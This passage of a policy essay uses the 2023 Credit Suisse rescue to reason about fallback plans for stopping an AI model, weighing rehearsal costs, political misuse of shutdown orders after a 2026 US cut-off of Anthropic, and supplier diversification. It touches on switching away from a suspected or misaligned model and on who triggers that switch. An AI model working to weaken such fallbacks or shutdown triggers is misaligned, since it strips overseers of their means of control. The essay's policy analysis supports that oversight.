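Credit Suisse was the first global bank to come close to using such a plan. From 2012 to 2022 it made a net loss of 32.3 billion Swiss francs and paid out almost as much in bonuses (a franc was worth a little over a dollar in 2023). In October 2022 a journalist's tweet set off rumours about the bank, and customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs.

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, began drafting a restructuring order that month. In November it rehearsed part of the plan with American and British authorities, using the bank's real figures. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) says this exercise helped make restructuring a viable alternative when the crisis peaked.

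In March 2023, several American banks failed and Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more. By Sunday 19 March, a plan for Credit Suisse was ready. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), it would have wiped out the shareholders, converted more than 50 billion francs of bonds into shares and installed new managers. The bank would have opened on Monday with exceptionally high capital, equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily.

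Instead, the Swiss government arranged for UBS, the country's other global bank, to take over Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered large emergency loans. An emergency decree denied shareholders of both banks a vote on the deal. Holders of about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds got nothing, although bondholders normally get paid before shareholders. The takeover held, UBS gave up the guarantee in August without using it, and Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans.

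Swiss officials said they set the plan aside because they feared that imposing losses on bondholders might spread panic in already nervous markets, and doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse on its own. Staff at the American securities regulator also foresaw legal difficulties in converting bonds held by American investors. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she didn't want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank (BusinessLIVE, 2023).

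They may have overestimated the danger. Thirteen large investors told the Financial Stability Board that July that markets had mostly expected a bail-in, and they regarded the bank's troubles as specific to it. Most of the people a Swiss expert group interviewed also rated the risk of a global crisis considerably lower than the central bank and the finance ministry did. But both groups were speaking afterwards, when it was easier to be calm because no panic had occurred.

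### Whether the plan failed

The Financial Stability Board concludes that its standards are sound, because they gave the Swiss an "executable alternative" to the takeover. It is judging its own work, and a critic could reply that an untried plan should not be called executable. Still, FINMA says it would have imposed the plan that same Sunday if the merger talks had failed. The officials therefore had a fallback other than nationalisation, which they had rejected early on. This may have strengthened their bargaining position with UBS, though there is no direct evidence that it got them better terms. The prosecutors who dealt with HSBC had no comparable plan, and they gave up on a guilty plea.

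So the plan was probably a credible alternative, but officials will avoid being the first to use such a plan if they can find anything more familiar. They were less reluctant with smaller banks. That spring American authorities used their resolution powers on three regional lenders, including Silicon Valley Bank, without rescuing the shareholders. They had done little planning for those banks, and they needed exceptional measures to protect uninsured deposits at two of them.

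The case is weaker evidence about delay, because depositors forced the timing in March and we can't tell whether having a plan made the authorities act any earlier. Separately, the published figures delayed recognition of the bank's weakness, and a plan for failure can't help much while the figures hide the need for it. In 2017 FINMA had granted Credit Suisse's parent company relief under the capital rules, which made the company look better capitalised than it was. The parliamentary inquiry found that, without this relief, the company's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum.

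The preparations also had gaps. In 2016, the Financial Stability Board had recommended that governments have a public source of emergency loans for banks in resolution. The Swiss regulator and central bank wanted one by 2018, but the government did not settle the outline until 2022. It created one by emergency law in the bank's last days, according to Swissinfo. In its reply to the inquiry, the government stressed the finding that the takeover was preferable to the alternatives.

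Credit Suisse decided three times between October and December 2022 not to draw on emergency loans, partly because reporting them would have alarmed people. An AI developer would have the same reason not to send out a fallback notice, because every customer would learn from it that the developer's best model was under suspicion. This is a good argument for letting someone other than the developer trigger the switch to the fallback.

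The takeover may also have made the next crisis harder to handle. Switzerland's one remaining global bank is larger than before, and there is no bigger Swiss bank to buy it if it fails. Similarly, if a government freezes one popular AI model and everyone moves to its largest rival, freezing the rival would then do more economic damage.

### What it costs to stay ready

A fallback is insurance against having to stop a model. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a model must be stopped, and a working fallback cuts the cost of stopping it from 100 to 10. The fallback is then worth 5% of 90, or 4.5 a year, before counting the benefit of acting sooner. Fallbacks become less reliable over time as software changes, staff leave, and the old model no longer fits the products built around the new one. If an untested fallback works only half the time, it is worth 2.25 a year. An annual rehearsal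 that raises its chance of working to 90% adds 1.8, so the rehearsal is worth doing if it costs less than that.

Companies may still fail to rehearse doing without a system. Credit Suisse could have borrowed more from the Swiss central bank in March 2023 if it had prepared more collateral, but it apparently hadn't, and the central bank had no power to make it. A fallback rule for AI would need to give a regulator the power to make companies prepare.

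Human skills also decay without practice. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing work to AI doesn't by itself take away people's control, provided they keep real decision rights and ways of replacing the system. If the replacement is a team of people, the organisation has to keep employing them and giving them practice, which removes part of the saving that made AI attractive.

A weaker model may also be unable to do the work. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that in the three days before the June shutdown, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in one day, a job its engineers had expected to take more than two months. No fallback would have matched that, but Stripe could have waited, unlike a hospital checking drug doses. In cybersecurity, Woodward and Rogoyski think weaker models can handle much routine work, such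 as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to patch first. They describe this as "a floor, not parity", because attackers may be using something better.

### Misuse of the switch

Reducing the economic damage from cutting off a company makes it easier to do so for bad reasons as well as good ones. A minister who expects a political gain worth 20 from punishing a company might hesitate if doing so would cost the economy 100, but not if it would cost 10. The events of 2026 make this a serious worry. A federal judge found that the American government had banned Anthropic's products partly to punish the company for criticising it in public, but she did not issue her final ruling until six months after the ban.

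The June order raised the same fear abroad. Within a week of the order, DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) asked whether it would set a far-reaching precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse the power now that they have seen it work, and warn that a government can restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

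If customers abroad have their own fallbacks, a threat to cut them off loses most of its force, as Hirschman's theory would predict. But a government that requires fallbacks at home makes its own orders to stop a system less disruptive and therefore more tempting. It could offset this by publishing its criteria for such orders and consulting allies first, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Having orders lapse after a few weeks unless an independent body renews them would also make abuse harder, without slowing the response to a real emergency.

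### Diversification since June 2026

The June shutdown gave foreign customers a strong reason to prepare, and some had already started. Executives from Siemens, Renault, the telecoms company Orange and the software firm ChapsVision told Reuters that month that their companies already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models to avoid relying on one provider. Siemens, for example, uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as well as Nvidia's Nemotron.

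A Taiwanese summary of the same reporting, 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026), adds that the restrictions were speeding up this diversification. It gives no figures, and companies were also diversifying because of price. Renault said the rising cost of using AI was changing its strategy, and Orange cited Uber, which had spent its 2026 AI budget in four months.

Governments have tried to secure access to American models as well as to replace them. Five days after the order, President Emmanuel Macron of France discussed with G7 leaders and AI executives how "trusted partners" might get the most advanced ones, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026). Hosting the servers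 in Europe might not help much, since American export rules would still bind the company that owned the model.

European partnerships and start-ups have also attracted new investment, though *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) names funding and regulation as obstacles. But the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading models, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips.

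Many customers are therefore moving part of their dependence to China. Octave Klaba, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, said that Chinese models now dominate open-weight AI because American developers have turned to closed ones. Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home. The comparison is partly right, because the Chinese government can't switch off a copy that is already in Paris. But it can withhold the next version, and running the model can require very expensive hardware. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it.

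Washington might restrict these models too. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies urged it to keep them available. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to store an open-weight model at home with enough chips to run it. They also recommend testing the switchover regularly.

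Using suppliers from different countries can make losing both at once much less likely. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a sudden cut-off in any year. If the risks are independent, a customer with two suppliers has a 0.25% chance of losing both. If both are American and half of the cut-offs that hit one also hit the other, the chance is 2.5%, ten times higher. A customer with an American supplier therefore reduces its dependence by adding a Chinese one, but replacing the American supplier mostly shifts the dependence to the Chinese one. Europe partly reduced its dependence and partly shifted it when it replaced Russian gas with gas from Norway and LNG exporters.

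These customers, however, are preparing for a hostile order from Washington, not for a misaligned model. A second supplier in another country protects them from such an order, but its model may have the same flaw as the first supplier's.
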